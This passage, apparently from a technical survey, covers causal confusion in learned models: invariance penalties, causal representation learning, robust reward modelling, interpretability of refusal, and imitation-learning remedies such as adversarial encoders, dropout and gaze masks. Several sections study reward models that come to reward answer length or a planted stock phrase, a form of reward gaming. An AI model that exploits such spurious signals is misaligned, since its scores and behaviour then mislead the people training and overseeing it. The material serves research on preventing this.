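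| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

Plain training gets 52.0% on Colored MNIST here, compared with 17.1% earlier, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable, but the invariance methods no longer have an advantage. On the other three datasets, which contain images of objects, this is probably because people labeled the images by looking at them. Arjovsky and colleagues expect the relation between image and label to be stable in such cases, which leaves little for an invariance penalty to correct. These benchmarks may therefore be less informative about problems with hidden causes than about ordinary image recognition.

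### Imitation and agents that act

*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) applies the idea to imitation learning. The target is the expert's action, and each environment is a set of demonstrations recorded under the same conditions. The policy should then rely on features whose relation to the expert's action is the same in every environment.

The learner's own driving is, in effect, another environment. When the invented car follows its camera on the first road, the light repeats the camera's previous reading. The chance of a hazard when the light is on therefore falls from 0.80 to 0.57, while the chance of a hazard when the camera reads "hazard" stays at 0.69. A relation that is stable in the demonstrations is more likely to hold when the learner drives, but the demonstrations can't guarantee it.

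Ahuja and colleagues' division suggests when an invariance penalty should help. If the learner sees everything that guided the expert, cloning on varied data should find the same policy without the penalty, as Spencer and colleagues argued. If the expert had information that the learner lacked, the penalty could in principle remove a bias that more data would not.

The most direct evidence about agents that act comes from reinforcement learning. Krueger and colleagues added nuisance variables to the observations in two simulated control tasks, one with a walking figure and one with a finger spinning an object. Averaged over ten runs, agents trained with risk extrapolation did better than those trained with IRM or without a penalty. The training settings were chosen on a third task, which makes this a fairer test than the original digit experiment. But the nuisance variables were added deliberately,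 so the test doesn't show how the method handles unplanned ones.

### Adapting a pretrained model

Developers who fine-tune a pretrained model often have only one dataset. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, use the pretrained model as a substitute for a second environment. Their example is a classifier that learns to treat the word "Amazon" as a sign of a positive review because most Amazon reviews in its training data are positive. It fails when most reviews from that source become negative. The problem is a hidden variable U that influences the text x as well as the label y:

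P(y | x) = Σ P(y | u, x) × P(u | x)

The first factor stays the same when the model is deployed, but the second can change. Yu and colleagues therefore aim to estimate P(y | do(x)), which doesn't depend on how U and the text were linked in training. Their method has three parts.

1. Represent each text twice, once with the original pretrained model and once with the fine-tuned one, and learn a component C that both representations share. C stands for the stable content.
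2. Extract low-level "local" features from the intermediate layers of the fine-tuned model. These include cues such as the name of the source.
3. Predict the label from a text's own C combined with the local features of other texts, and average the results.

Suppose half of the training reviews contain the "Amazon" cue, and the classifier would rate a lukewarm review as positive with probability 0.9 with the cue and 0.3 without it. The averaged prediction is 0.6 whether or not the review mentions Amazon.

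Yu and colleagues applied the method to the language model BERT, adding nuisance correlations to its training text. They report that the method did better than general-purpose methods for handling new environments. The proof behind it assumes that whatever the two representations share comes from the stable content. But a nuisance correlation learned in pretraining could appear in both representations and be mistaken for stable content. Yu and colleagues present their causal graph as a guide for designing the method, not as a description of how language works.

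*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes a method that takes less compute and keeps almost all of the trained network. It assumes that the network has already learned the right features alongside the wrong ones through ordinary training. Developers therefore retrain only the last layer, which weights those features, on a small dataset where every combination of label and nuisance variable is equally common. This is similar to the hope, from the debate about scale, that fine-tuning could simply change which of its existing features a model uses.

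For the car, the rarest combination of light and hazard occurs in 40 of the 1,000 steps on the first road, so a balanced set would contain 40 steps of each of the four combinations, or 160 in total. In that set the light doesn't help predict braking, and the best rule is to follow the camera. But the developers could assemble this set only if they knew that the light was the problem.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined last-layer retraining and applied it to medical data. It could improve accuracy for the groups where accuracy was lowest, but the retrained models remained susceptible to nuisance correlations. Retraining the last layer can't separate a cause from a nuisance variable if earlier layers have blended them into the same features. Mask searches had a similar problem with the mixed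 MountainCar inputs.

### Finding environments that differ in the right way

Most of these methods require data from suitable environments instead of knowledge of the nuisance variable, and data rarely come divided into such environments. Dividing one dataset at random doesn't help, because both halves follow the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that dividing it by an arbitrary variable can create new correlations or destroy the stable relation. If the car's developers split the first road's recordings by whether the light was on, the chance of braking after a "hazard" reading would be 97% in one part and 32% in the other, so an invariance test would reject the camera.

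The developers need two roads where hazards are equally common but last for different lengths of time. Two real roads would probably differ in both ways, and the developers may not know how common hazards are on either. Methods that use several environments to recover latent variables, such as the hazard, also depend on how those environments differ.

For a reward model, the environments might be groups of raters or kinds of prompt. If one group prefers long answers and another doesn't, an invariance penalty can discourage the model from rewarding length. The penalty doesn't do this if every group prefers long answers, because the relation between length and the recorded choices is then stable across groups.

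## Causal representation learning

Mask searches, invariance tests and edited examples are all ways of choosing among variables that somebody has already named, such as the brake light or the length of an answer. Camera images and text aren't already divided into such variables. The same pixel can show a pedestrian in one frame and a dashboard lamp in the next. In MountainCar, blending just three inputs somewhat lowered the reward achieved by de Haan and colleagues' mask search.

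The invented car shows how badly blending can go. Score the camera reading 1 for "hazard" and 0 for "clear", and the brake light 1 for on and 0 for off. Suppose the learner receives only their sum and difference:

p = camera + light

q = camera − light

These two numbers contain everything the original inputs did, since half of p + q is the camera reading. But a mask can now hide only p, q or both. With p alone, the best-fitting policy brakes only when p is 2, which means both signals are on. With both inputs, it also brakes only when both signals are on, as before. With q alone or neither input, it never brakes. A car that starts with its light off therefore never brakes under any mask. All four masks score 80% in trial runs, so the search has no basis for choosing among them.

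### What the method tries to recover

Causal representation learning tries to undo the blending. Schölkopf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write the observation X as

X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ)

where S₁ to Sₙ are a small number of latent variables and G is an unknown function that turns them into, say, an image. Each latent variable depends on its direct causes and on some noise of its own:

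Sᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of Sᵢ, Uᵢ)

The learner observes only X and must recover the latent variables and the graph that connects them. When a finger pushes a cube, many pixels change, but a good representation would record only the finger's new position and the cube's resulting new position.

*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains that causal discovery differs from causal representation learning because it starts with already measured variables and looks only for the arrows between them. Disentanglement looks for the variables, but most work on it assumes they are independent, which amounts to a graph with no arrows. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that a knife and a fork tend to appear together, yet a useful representation should still treat them as separate. Assuming independence would also be a mistake in driving, where hazards and brake lights go together.

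Most of the theory concerns identifiability, which is whether the data and the stated assumptions leave only one answer, up to harmless relabelling. In the strong version, each learned variable matches exactly one true variable, though the order and units may differ. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) describes a weaker but often more realistic version, in which the learner recovers blocks of variables but can't separate the variables within a block. In the car example, a block containing both the camera reading and the light would be no improvement on p and q.

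### Why one set of recordings is not enough

Take two independent latent variables, z₁ and z₂, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points. Now turn the axes through an angle θ:

u₁ = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ

u₂ = −z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ

Both new variables have variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. Their covariance is −sin θ cos θ + sin θ cos θ = 0, which makes them independent because they are jointly normal. So u₁ and u₂ meet every condition z₁ and z₂ met. A learner could attribute its observations to either pair, with a different G to match, and more data from the same source would never help it choose between them.

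Suppose there is also a second environment, where something raises the variance of z₁ to 4 and leaves z₂ alone. The cloud is now an ellipse, and the covariance of u₁ and u₂ becomes

−4 sin θ cos θ + sin θ cos θ = −3 sin θ cos θ

This is zero only if θ is a multiple of 90°.

| Angle of the learner's axes | Correlation of u₁ and u₂, first environment | Correlation, second environment |
|---|---|---|
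| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 0 | −0.54 |
| 45° | 0 | −0.60 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

A learner that requires independent variables in both environments must reject rotations of 30° and 45°. It can't reject a 90° rotation, which only swaps the two variables and reverses the sign of one. The data don't determine the variables' units either, because halving a variable and doubling its effect on the observations leaves the data unchanged. The second environment therefore fixes the axes up to order, sign and scale. If both variances had risen to 4, the second environment would not have helped, because the cloud would have stayed round.

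*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the same problem arises for any set of two or more independent latent variables that has a probability density. For example, one can convert each uniform variable to a normal one, rotate them, and convert back. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data would not help.

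The theorem depends on how little the learner may assume. A classical result in signal processing shows that if G is linear and the variables aren't normally distributed, independence alone is enough to find them. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. They looked for signs of this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the strength of the training penalty seemed to matter more than the method. Some models separated the variables well, but the team found no reliable way to pick them out without labels for the true variables. Better separation also didn't clearly reduce the amount of data needed for later tasks.

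### Data that separate the variables

For the car with blended inputs, setting the brake light by coin flip provides the missing environment. In the original recordings, the camera reads "hazard" on 26% of steps and the light is on for 20%, so p averages 0.46 and q averages 0.06. With the coin, the light is on half the time, and the averages become 0.76 and −0.24. Apart from rescaling, p + q is the only weighted combination of the two whose average stays the same, at 0.52, and it equals twice the camera reading. p − q, which equals twice the light, is the only combination uncorrelated with the camera reading while the coin is in use.

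The learner had to be told that the blending was linear, but not what the coin controlled. A mask search can now hide the light again. But the theorems in this field assume that different latent states always produce different observations, and a camera that reports "clear" for one hazard in ten breaks that assumption. The learner can recover the camera reading but not the hazard, so these methods don't restore information that the sensors missed.

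Researchers can't randomize most variables in an image. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) instead uses pairs of observations taken before and after a change. In each pair, at most one variable is set at random, regardless of its usual causes, while the noise affecting each of the others stays the same. The pairs aren't labeled with the variable that was set.

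1. Pairs produced by different interventions lie on different surfaces in the space of possible pairs, so the learner can sort them by target.
2. The target's new value doesn't depend on anything in the earlier scene. A learned variable that blended the target with something else would still depend on the earlier scene, so the data exclude it.
3. Once each learned variable matches one true variable, the arrows between them follow.

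The remaining ambiguity is harmless. Two people could describe the same row of dominoes differently, one by which are standing, counted from the front, and the other by which have fallen, counted from the back.

The team's first program represented the causal graph explicitly and tended to get stuck on wrong graphs, because finding the graph required knowing the variables and vice versa. A second program encoded each scene by the noise terms behind its variables. With this encoding, changing one variable alters only that variable's entry, even if the effects spread to other variables. The second program reliably recovered the variables and the graph from simple images, including images of a simulated robot arm among causally connected light switches.

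Sequences of actions are another source of evidence. According to Brehmer and colleagues, Lippe and colleagues had earlier learned causal representations from time series with labelled interventions. Their approach assumes that effects are delayed, which would fit a brake light that shows what the car did one step ago.

Experimenters who can set individual latent variables don't need matched pairs. If a car always stays between 10 and 50 metres behind the one in front, the two positions plotted against each other fill a slanted band. Parking the rear car collapses the band to a line along which only the front car's position varies. In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) use such changes in the range of possible values to prove that perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes, identify the latent variables up to order and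 scale. After imperfect interventions, each estimated variable may stay mixed with a few others.

Other results assume more knowledge of the interventions. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) list a 2023 result by von Kügelgen and colleagues among those that rely on perfect interventions and on "coupled" environments, meaning that the learner knows which environments share a target. Ng and colleagues prove that, when each intervention has a single target, this knowledge is equivalent to knowing the targets, apart from their names, which is a strong assumption when the variables have yet to be identified.

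| Data | What the data must provide | What the learner recovers | Difficulty on a real road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after pairs (Brehmer and colleagues) | At most one variable set at random, with all other noise unchanged | Each variable and the graph | Traffic doesn't hold still between frames |
| Time series with actions (Lippe and colleagues) | Labels for the interventions, and delayed effects | The causal variables | Someone must record what each action changed |
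| Perfect interventions on single variables (Ahuja and colleagues) | A latent variable set from outside | Each variable, up to order and scale | Someone must control weather, hazards and other drivers |
| Imperfect interventions (Ahuja and colleagues) | A latent variable disturbed but still influenced by its causes | Small blocks of variables | A nuisance variable may share a block with a cause |

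### How many interventions it takes

If each intervention has a single target, the number of environments has to grow in proportion to the number of latent variables, and an ordinary street scene may have hundreds. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, show that far fewer are enough if each intervention changes several variables at once. Their model is linear:

X = BZ

Z = AᵀZ + ν

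The matrix A holds the causal effects of the latent variables Z on one another, ν is independent noise, and B maps the latent variables to a larger number of observed variables. An intervention sets the variables it targets to zero. The learner is not given A, B, or the targets of each intervention.

Six variables, A to F, are enough to show the idea. Suppose there are four interventions:

| Environment | Frozen | Still varying |
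|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | D, E, F |
| 2 | A, D, E | B, C, F |
| 3 | B, D, F | A, C, E |
| 4 | C, E, F | A, B, D |

Each variable moves the observations in its own direction. Only A varies in both environment 3 and environment 4, so A's direction is the only one those two datasets share. Similar comparisons isolate the directions of the other five variables. The reduction in environments grows quickly with the number of variables. Thirteen environments of this kind, plus one with no intervention, could cover 1,000 variables, whereas intervening on one variable at a time would take about 1,000 environments.

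The theorem requires that, for any two variables, some environment freezes the first but not the second, and another freezes the second but not the first. It also requires two noise settings between which each variable's noise variance changes by a different factor, as with the 4 and the 1 in the rotation example. Lee and colleagues bound the error for finite data, while most earlier theory assumed infinite data. The main limitation is the model, because images aren't linear in the positions of the objects they show and real interventions seldom freeze anything exactly.

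Ng and colleagues drop both restrictions. They allow almost any smooth, invertible G and imperfect interventions on several unknown targets, although their main theorem assumes that each latent variable is a function of its causes plus normal noise. This generality requires more environments. One condition alone requires 2n + m + 1, where n is the number of variables and m is the number of pairs that stay dependent once all the other variables are known. Ten variables with 15 such pairs would need 36 environments, and even then each learned variable could stay mixed with some of its direct causes. The researchers tested the theory in simulations.

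Even with fewer environments, every variable still has to be disturbed. If nobody froze F in the example, environments 3 and 4 would share two directions, A's and F's, and comparing those environments would no longer separate A from F. The same would happen to B, C, D and E, so every frozen variable might contain an unknown amount of F.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* that real experiments usually disturb only some of the latent variables. Biologists switch genes on or off in individual cells and measure how the activity of other genes changes. One widely used dataset has about 284 distinct perturbations, while cells of this kind have about 19,264 measured genes. Comparing these counts somewhat overstates the shortage of perturbations, because a few latent processes might control thousands of genes, but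 the objection still holds for any process that no experiment disturbs. Most of the cell's activity never responds, and Jiang and colleagues argue that existing methods mix this background into the variables meant to represent the perturbations. Their own model has a more limited goal. It uses undisturbed cells to learn the background as one block, then looks for separate causal variables only among the parts that respond.

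### A reward model split in two

A language model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, from which an ordinary reward model computes its score. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide the embedding into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512. The score of their model, CausalRM, depends only on the causal part. Training minimises

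L = L_pref + 0.001 K_c + 0.001 K_n + 0.001 L_rec − 0.05 L_adv

- L_pref is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the scores of the two answers.
- K_c and K_n measure how far the causal and non-causal parts depart from a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information each can carry.
- L_rec is the error when a decoder rebuilds the embedding from both parts together, so that the split doesn't throw information away.
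- L_adv is the error of a second scorer, which tries to predict the preference from the non-causal part. This scorer trains to lower its error while the rest of the network trains to raise it, and the contest drives anything that predicts the preference out of the non-causal part.

The table compares CausalRM with an ordinary reward model and two others. GoalRM adds a training objective that separates the representations of good and bad answers. InfoRM limits the information in the embedding but doesn't split the embedding. Figures are percentages, and where the team reports repeat runs, they are averages over three runs.

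| Test | Ordinary | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better maths solution, familiar problems | 67.9 | 68.3 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| The same, unfamiliar problems | 83.0 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
| Choosing the better reply in dialogue, familiar data | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| The same, unfamiliar data | 59.7 | 60.7 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Correct maths answers from the trained policy, familiar problems | 67.8 | 72.5 | 48.0 | 74.0 |
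| The same, unfamiliar problems | 83.1 | 88.5 | 49.9 | 89.6 |

Unlike Crome, this reward model has been used to train a policy, which is a harder test. It beat ordinary training there by a large margin, more than six points, but beat GoalRM by only 1.5 points on familiar problems and 1.1 on unfamiliar ones. InfoRM's collapse is weak evidence about causes, because its policy often failed to put the final answer in the required format. In dialogue, another language model preferred the CausalRM policy's reply in 54.8% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's reply in 12.1%. Training the reward model took 4 to 6.5 hours on eight GPUs, and training the policy took another 22 to 26.

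Yang and colleagues also tested two nuisance variables directly, one of which was length. They compared scores for maths solutions of different lengths, which should have been similar because all the solutions were correct. CausalRM's average score hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups, compared with 0.12 and 0.09 for two methods that were told in advance to ignore length.

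For the other test, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred replies in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both. Accuracy on familiar data fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model, 8.9 for GoalRM and 4.0 for InfoRM, but only 1.7 for CausalRM.

These are good results, but it is unclear why the split should be causal. Every loss term that involves the preference treats all predictors of it alike. If length or a stock phrase helps to predict which answer people chose, L_pref rewards the causal part for including it, and L_adv pushes it out of the non-causal part. In 64% of training pairs only the preferred reply had the planted phrase, and in 4% only the rejected one did, so choosing the reply with the phrase and guessing otherwise would be right 80% of the time. None of the four models did that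 well on ordinary dialogue. The loss therefore strongly favors putting the phrase in the causal part.

Something else must have kept the phrase from dominating the scores. The limit on information in the causal part, the most obvious candidate, seems to have contributed little, since removing it lowered accuracy on the altered familiar data only from 70.6% to 70.1%. Removing the limit on the *non-causal* part lowered it to 63.9%. Yang and colleagues suggest that an unrestricted non-causal part gives the network an easy route for signals specific to the dataset. That doesn't explain how the score, which is calculated without the non-causal part, depends less on the phrase.

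In the example of the invented car, the light and the camera reading both help to predict braking, so the same loss would put both in the causal part, and the car would keep waiting for both signals. CausalRM trains on one set of comparisons, without interventions, matched pairs or a second environment. It can usefully discard details that don't predict the preference, but it can't distinguish a cause from a nuisance variable that predicts well.

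### Reading variables out of a trained model

Another way to detect causal confusion would be to examine which variables a trained model uses internally. Interpretability researchers often do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's activations (its internal numbers) as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. An auditor might hope to find one feature for an answer's length and another for its accuracy.

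In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that such claims face the same limits as causal representation learning, with activations in place of pixels. More than one set of features can reconstruct the activations accurately. Written descriptions of when each feature activates don't show which set is correct either, and the paper cites evidence that they can score highly even on random structure.

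If a researcher can predict a language model's refusals of harmful requests from the activations in one layer, that layer contains information about refusal, but an earlier layer might be influencing both the activations and the refusals. Replacing the activations and seeing more refusals is stronger evidence that they affect refusal, since it shows that the change works on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change would work against new attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

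Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from matched pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. The method recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale, but if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it finds a mixture of the two. Someone auditing a reward model would have the same problem if accuracy and length always rose together in the answers.

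An auditor could argue that a test only has to work, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have induced refusals by adding a suitable direction to a model's activations. Language models are also much easier to experiment on than roads, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt while changing only one thing inside the model. But what the added direction means is still in dispute, and finding out requires many runs and people to judge the outputs.

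### What alignment could gain

Causal representation learning would make other methods for solving causal confusion usable on images and text by separating the variables in them. A mask search could then hide a nuisance variable that no single pixel or activation represents, and an invariance test could examine variables that no developer had thought to list. Separating the variables would not solve causal confusion by itself, since the hypothetical car went wrong even though the light and the camera reading were separate inputs.

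Recovering the causal variables does not determine how a system will behave in new conditions. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a separate problem and derive further conditions under which two models that agree on the observed data must also agree on a new case. Li and colleagues tested causal constraints on CausalVerse, a benchmark for these methods, and found that their benefit depended strongly on whether the training task was to rebuild the input, fill in missing parts or match related views.

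No study has yet combined guaranteed recovery of causal variables with policy training on realistic tasks. Brehmer and colleagues can guarantee the variables they recover, but they experiment on simple images and don't use the variables to train a policy. Yang and colleagues train policies for realistic tasks without such a guarantee. A convincing demonstration would recover the variables from data that meet a theorem's conditions, use them to train a reward model and then a policy, and test the policy where the nuisance correlation no longer holds. It would also compare the results with those of an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, since the extra interventions or pairs might account for all of the improvement.

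Crome's edited answers already provide some of the data for this, as before-and-after pairs that are each meant to change one attribute. But edits for accuracy can also change length, so a method that learned from these pairs might recover accuracy and length as a single variable.

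## Architectures and training penalties that limit what a model can use

A developer can also leave the recordings as they are and limit what the model takes from them. The developer can hide the nuisance variable from the part of the model that chooses actions, or make the variable so unreliable during training that the model does better without it. De Haan and colleagues' masks also hide inputs, but finding the right mask requires trial runs or an expert's answers. Other methods replace that search with the designer's knowledge of what the nuisance variable is, what form it takes, or what people attend to while they do the task.

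A designer who knows about the hypothetical car's brake light can cover it, and the car then relies on its camera. Hiding a nuisance variable is harder when the same input also carries useful information. Two successive video frames, for example, show how fast the other cars are moving, but also what the car itself just did.

### Removing a known nuisance variable

Policies that take recent history as input often become copycats that repeat the expert's previous action. Wen and colleagues split such a policy into an encoder, which turns the recent observations into a list of numbers e, and a decoder, which turns e into an action. A third network, the adversary, learns to predict the expert's previous action from e. They train the encoder to make that prediction fail, which pushes information about the previous action out of e.

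On its own, this pressure removes too much information. In the car's recordings, the light is on for 57% of steps with a "hazard" reading and 7% of steps with a "clear" reading, because hazards last for multiple steps. An adversary could guess from the camera reading whether the light is on, and the encoder would have to scramble that reading to prevent it. Wen and colleagues avoid this by also giving the adversary the expert's *current* action. The table shows the effect on the car.

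| Expert's current action | Camera | Steps | Light on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | hazard | 180 | 80% |
| Brakes | clear | 20 | 80% |
| Does not brake | hazard | 80 | 5% |
| Does not brake | clear | 720 | 5% |

Once the adversary knows whether the expert is braking, the camera reading adds nothing to its guess about the light. The encoder can keep the reading without penalty, while passing on the light would still help the adversary. The full training objective is

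error(F(e), aₜ) + λK − α × error(D(μ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

where F is the decoder, D is the adversary and aₜ is the expert's action at time t. The encoder outputs an average μ and a spread, and e is a random draw from that range. K is an information bottleneck, a limit on how much e can carry, like the ones in CausalRM. The encoder and decoder minimise the whole expression, and the adversary maximises it.

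The tests used six simulated robots whose observations gave joint positions but not velocities, so a policy needs at least two observations to work out a velocity. The table gives average rewards over five training runs. The unconditioned adversary doesn't see the current action, and both adversary columns include the bottleneck.

| Robot | Latest observation only | Two observations | Two, with dropout | Two, unconditioned adversary | Two, full method | Expert |
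|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 830 | 1,629 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 322 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 607 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −80 | −55 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 283 | 1,310 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 795 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

The full method beat ordinary cloning on all six tasks, and on several of them it did about as well as DAgger with 100 expert queries. Conditioning the adversary clearly helped in Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah but made no difference in Reacher or Walker2d. The bottleneck without an adversary reached 2,030 in Ant and 1,260 in HalfCheetah, so most of the gain in those two tasks came from limiting information in general.

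Measurements in Hopper confirm that the conditioned adversary removed the information in e about the previous action, beyond what the current action already gives. Wen and colleagues trained a new network to predict the previous action from e and the current action. Its error was 0.0004 when e came from the ordinary clone and 0.0060 when e came from a policy trained with the adversary alone. Predicting from only the current action gave a similar error of 0.0050. The adversarially trained policy's error on held-out expert actions was about ten times the clone's (0.0095 against 0.0009), yet it earned 683 points and the clone earned 293.

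Wen and colleagues had not yet found a significant improvement with image observations. The method also needs a nuisance variable that researchers can name and record, as they always can with the previous action.

### Dropping inputs at random

Dropout, the older and simpler remedy, sets chosen inputs to zero at random during training. ChauffeurNet (2018) applied it to a self-driving policy's record of the car's own past. Dropout works for the invented car if a dropped light looks the same as an unlit one. When training drops the light half the time, the light appears to be off in many more of the steps where the expert brakes. The chance of braking when only the camera shows a hazard rises from 32% to 58%, so the best rule is to follow the camera. Any dropout rate above 29% is enough to make that the best rule.

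Wen and colleagues applied dropout to the whole previous observation, and the policy usually did worse than with no remedy, as the table's dropout column shows. They point out that ChauffeurNet's nuisance variable was a single input, while theirs was a function of many inputs.

Images pose a similar difficulty, because dropping scattered pixels leaves most of an object visible. In 2021, Park, Seo and colleagues proposed OREO ("object-aware regularization"), which drops whole objects. A compression network first assigns each part of the image one of a limited set of codes. During training, OREO picks codes at random and hides every part of the image with those codes. The designer needs to know that the nuisance variable is an object, but not which object it is.

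That ignorance has a cost, which the car makes visible. Suppose training drops the light and the camera reading independently, at the same rate.

| Dropout rate for each input | Best-fitting rule | On the road, light off at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14% | Brake if both signal | Never brakes |
| 14% to 29% | Copy the light | Never brakes |
| Above 29% | Brake if either signals | Brakes at the first "hazard" reading and never moves again |

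No rate of random dropping produces the camera rule. Random dropping stops a policy from depending on any one input, which presumably helps when many parts of a scene indicate the right action and only one is misleading. With one good input and one bad one, it teaches the policy to rely on both. In the tests that *GABRIL* reports, OREO beat plain cloning on average over 15 Atari games, but it scored 831 to cloning's 1,002 in a version of Alien that displayed the previous action.

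### Letting people show what matters

A person who drives well rarely looks at the dashboard's brake indicator. *GABRIL* uses an eye tracker to turn that habit into a training signal. For each frame, the method builds a mask that is bright around the point where the player was looking and fades with distance. It adds fainter spots for the frames just before and after, since players remember what they have just seen and tend to look early at what will soon matter. A penalty then compares this mask with a map of where the policy's image network is most active:

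loss = cloning error + λ × (activity map − gaze mask)²

The policy does not require an eye tracker after training. The table shows the average improvement over plain cloning in the Atari games. Gaze-modulated dropout, an earlier method, uses the gaze record to determine which parts of the network's activity to drop.

| Method | Ordinary games | Games that display the previous action |
|---|---|---|
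| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL with OREO | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| GABRIL with gaze-modulated dropout | 22.7% | 32.7% |

GABRIL's advantage is greatest where the experimenters added a nuisance variable away from the action. In Qbert, the added number cut the clone's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and GABRIL raised it to 5,840. It brought no gain in RoadRunner. In a driving simulator, its gains over cloning were smaller, at 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones.

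The team recorded gaze data for 1,160 minutes of play and 71 minutes of driving, but in two games they examined more closely, gaze for a fifth of the recordings was enough for reasonable results. The more serious limit is that gaze gives only a location, so it can't separate two facts visible in the same place or show when the relevant thing happened. For this reason, the team doesn't offer GABRIL as a remedy for copycats.

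*CIVIL* requires more deliberate help from the teacher, who sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter before demonstrating a task. A camera tracks the markers' positions. During the demonstration, the teacher also says what matters, for instance "pick up the cup". Training has two phases.

1. Software blacks out everything in each image except the marked and mentioned objects. An encoder and a policy learn the task from these masked images, and part of the encoder's output has to match the markers' recorded positions.
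2. A second encoder sees the full images, without markers, and learns to produce the same features as the first. The robot uses this one after training.

Ten people tried CIVIL on a task in which a robot arm places a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes they recorded about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or 9 with markers and speech. The researchers then trained policies on either 15 ordinary demonstrations or 13 with markers and speech, which took the same time to record. The policy cloned from ordinary demonstrations succeeded in about 40% of tests, and CIVIL succeeded in more than 77%. Participants found the markers and speech easy to use, although eight of the ten had worked with robots before. The method looks worthwhile for a small team, since the added explanations helped far more than two extra demonstrations would have.

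The second phase can again let the model rely on the wrong objects, which the first phase had prevented. If a bowl always stands next to the cup, the second encoder can work out the cup's position from the bowl and still match the first encoder's features exactly. To address this, CIVIL can use optional "play data", extra scenes with objects in new places that need markers and descriptions but no demonstration. In a simulated test, CIVIL nearly always picked up a block from the middle of a table, where the block had never been in the demonstrations, while every other method in the comparison succeeded less than 20% of the time. The play data had random layouts, so it may account for part of that lead.

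### Robots that ignore their instructions

A causal confusion typical of vision-language-action models is identifying the task from the scene instead of the written instruction. If every demonstration in one kitchen involves the same task, the policy can identify the task from the kitchen alone.

*CofactVLA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares what a policy would do with its instruction and with the instruction masked. Whatever it does with the instruction masked must come from the scene. The base model, π₀.₅, produces a movement by starting from random noise and following a predicted velocity towards a finished action. This velocity is v with the instruction and u without it. The method follows v + 2w instead of v, where w is the part of v at right angles to u.

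Suppose u is (1, 0), a reach to the right towards a large mug, and the instruction changes the prediction to v = (0.8, 0.6). Then w is (0, 0.6), and the corrected velocity is (0.8, 1.8). The correction leaves the pull towards the mug at 0.8 and outweighs it by tripling the instruction's contribution from 0.6 to 1.8, although Zhang and colleagues describe this step as eradicating the visual bias.

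A covariance penalty uses the covariance matrix of the model's internal features, which records how they vary together. The method computes this matrix with and without the instruction, then subtracts the first from the second. It treats directions in which the features vary more without the instruction as visual bias and removes 15% of each feature's component along them. The proof that this removes the nuisance and spares the rest assumes that the nuisance directions are the ones with the largest difference. Removing 20% lowered success in simulation, perhaps because it also weakened visual features that the task needed.

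In real-robot tests with four tasks and 100 trials per task, CofactVLA raised average success from 71.0% to 90.8% in familiar conditions and from 23.5% to 75.8% in changed ones. The changes were mostly visual, such as a chequered tablecloth, paler plates or a tomato beside the apple. Only one task changed the instruction, by paraphrasing it. These results are strong evidence of robustness to new surroundings but weaker evidence that the robot obeys its instructions, because no test kept the scene the same and asked for a different action. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark of such changes, CofactVLA scored 69.1% overall against 67.9% for the best rival, but on changed instructions it scored 71.8% against the rival's 81.0%. That comparison leaves out π₀.₅ itself, so it doesn't show how much the method added.

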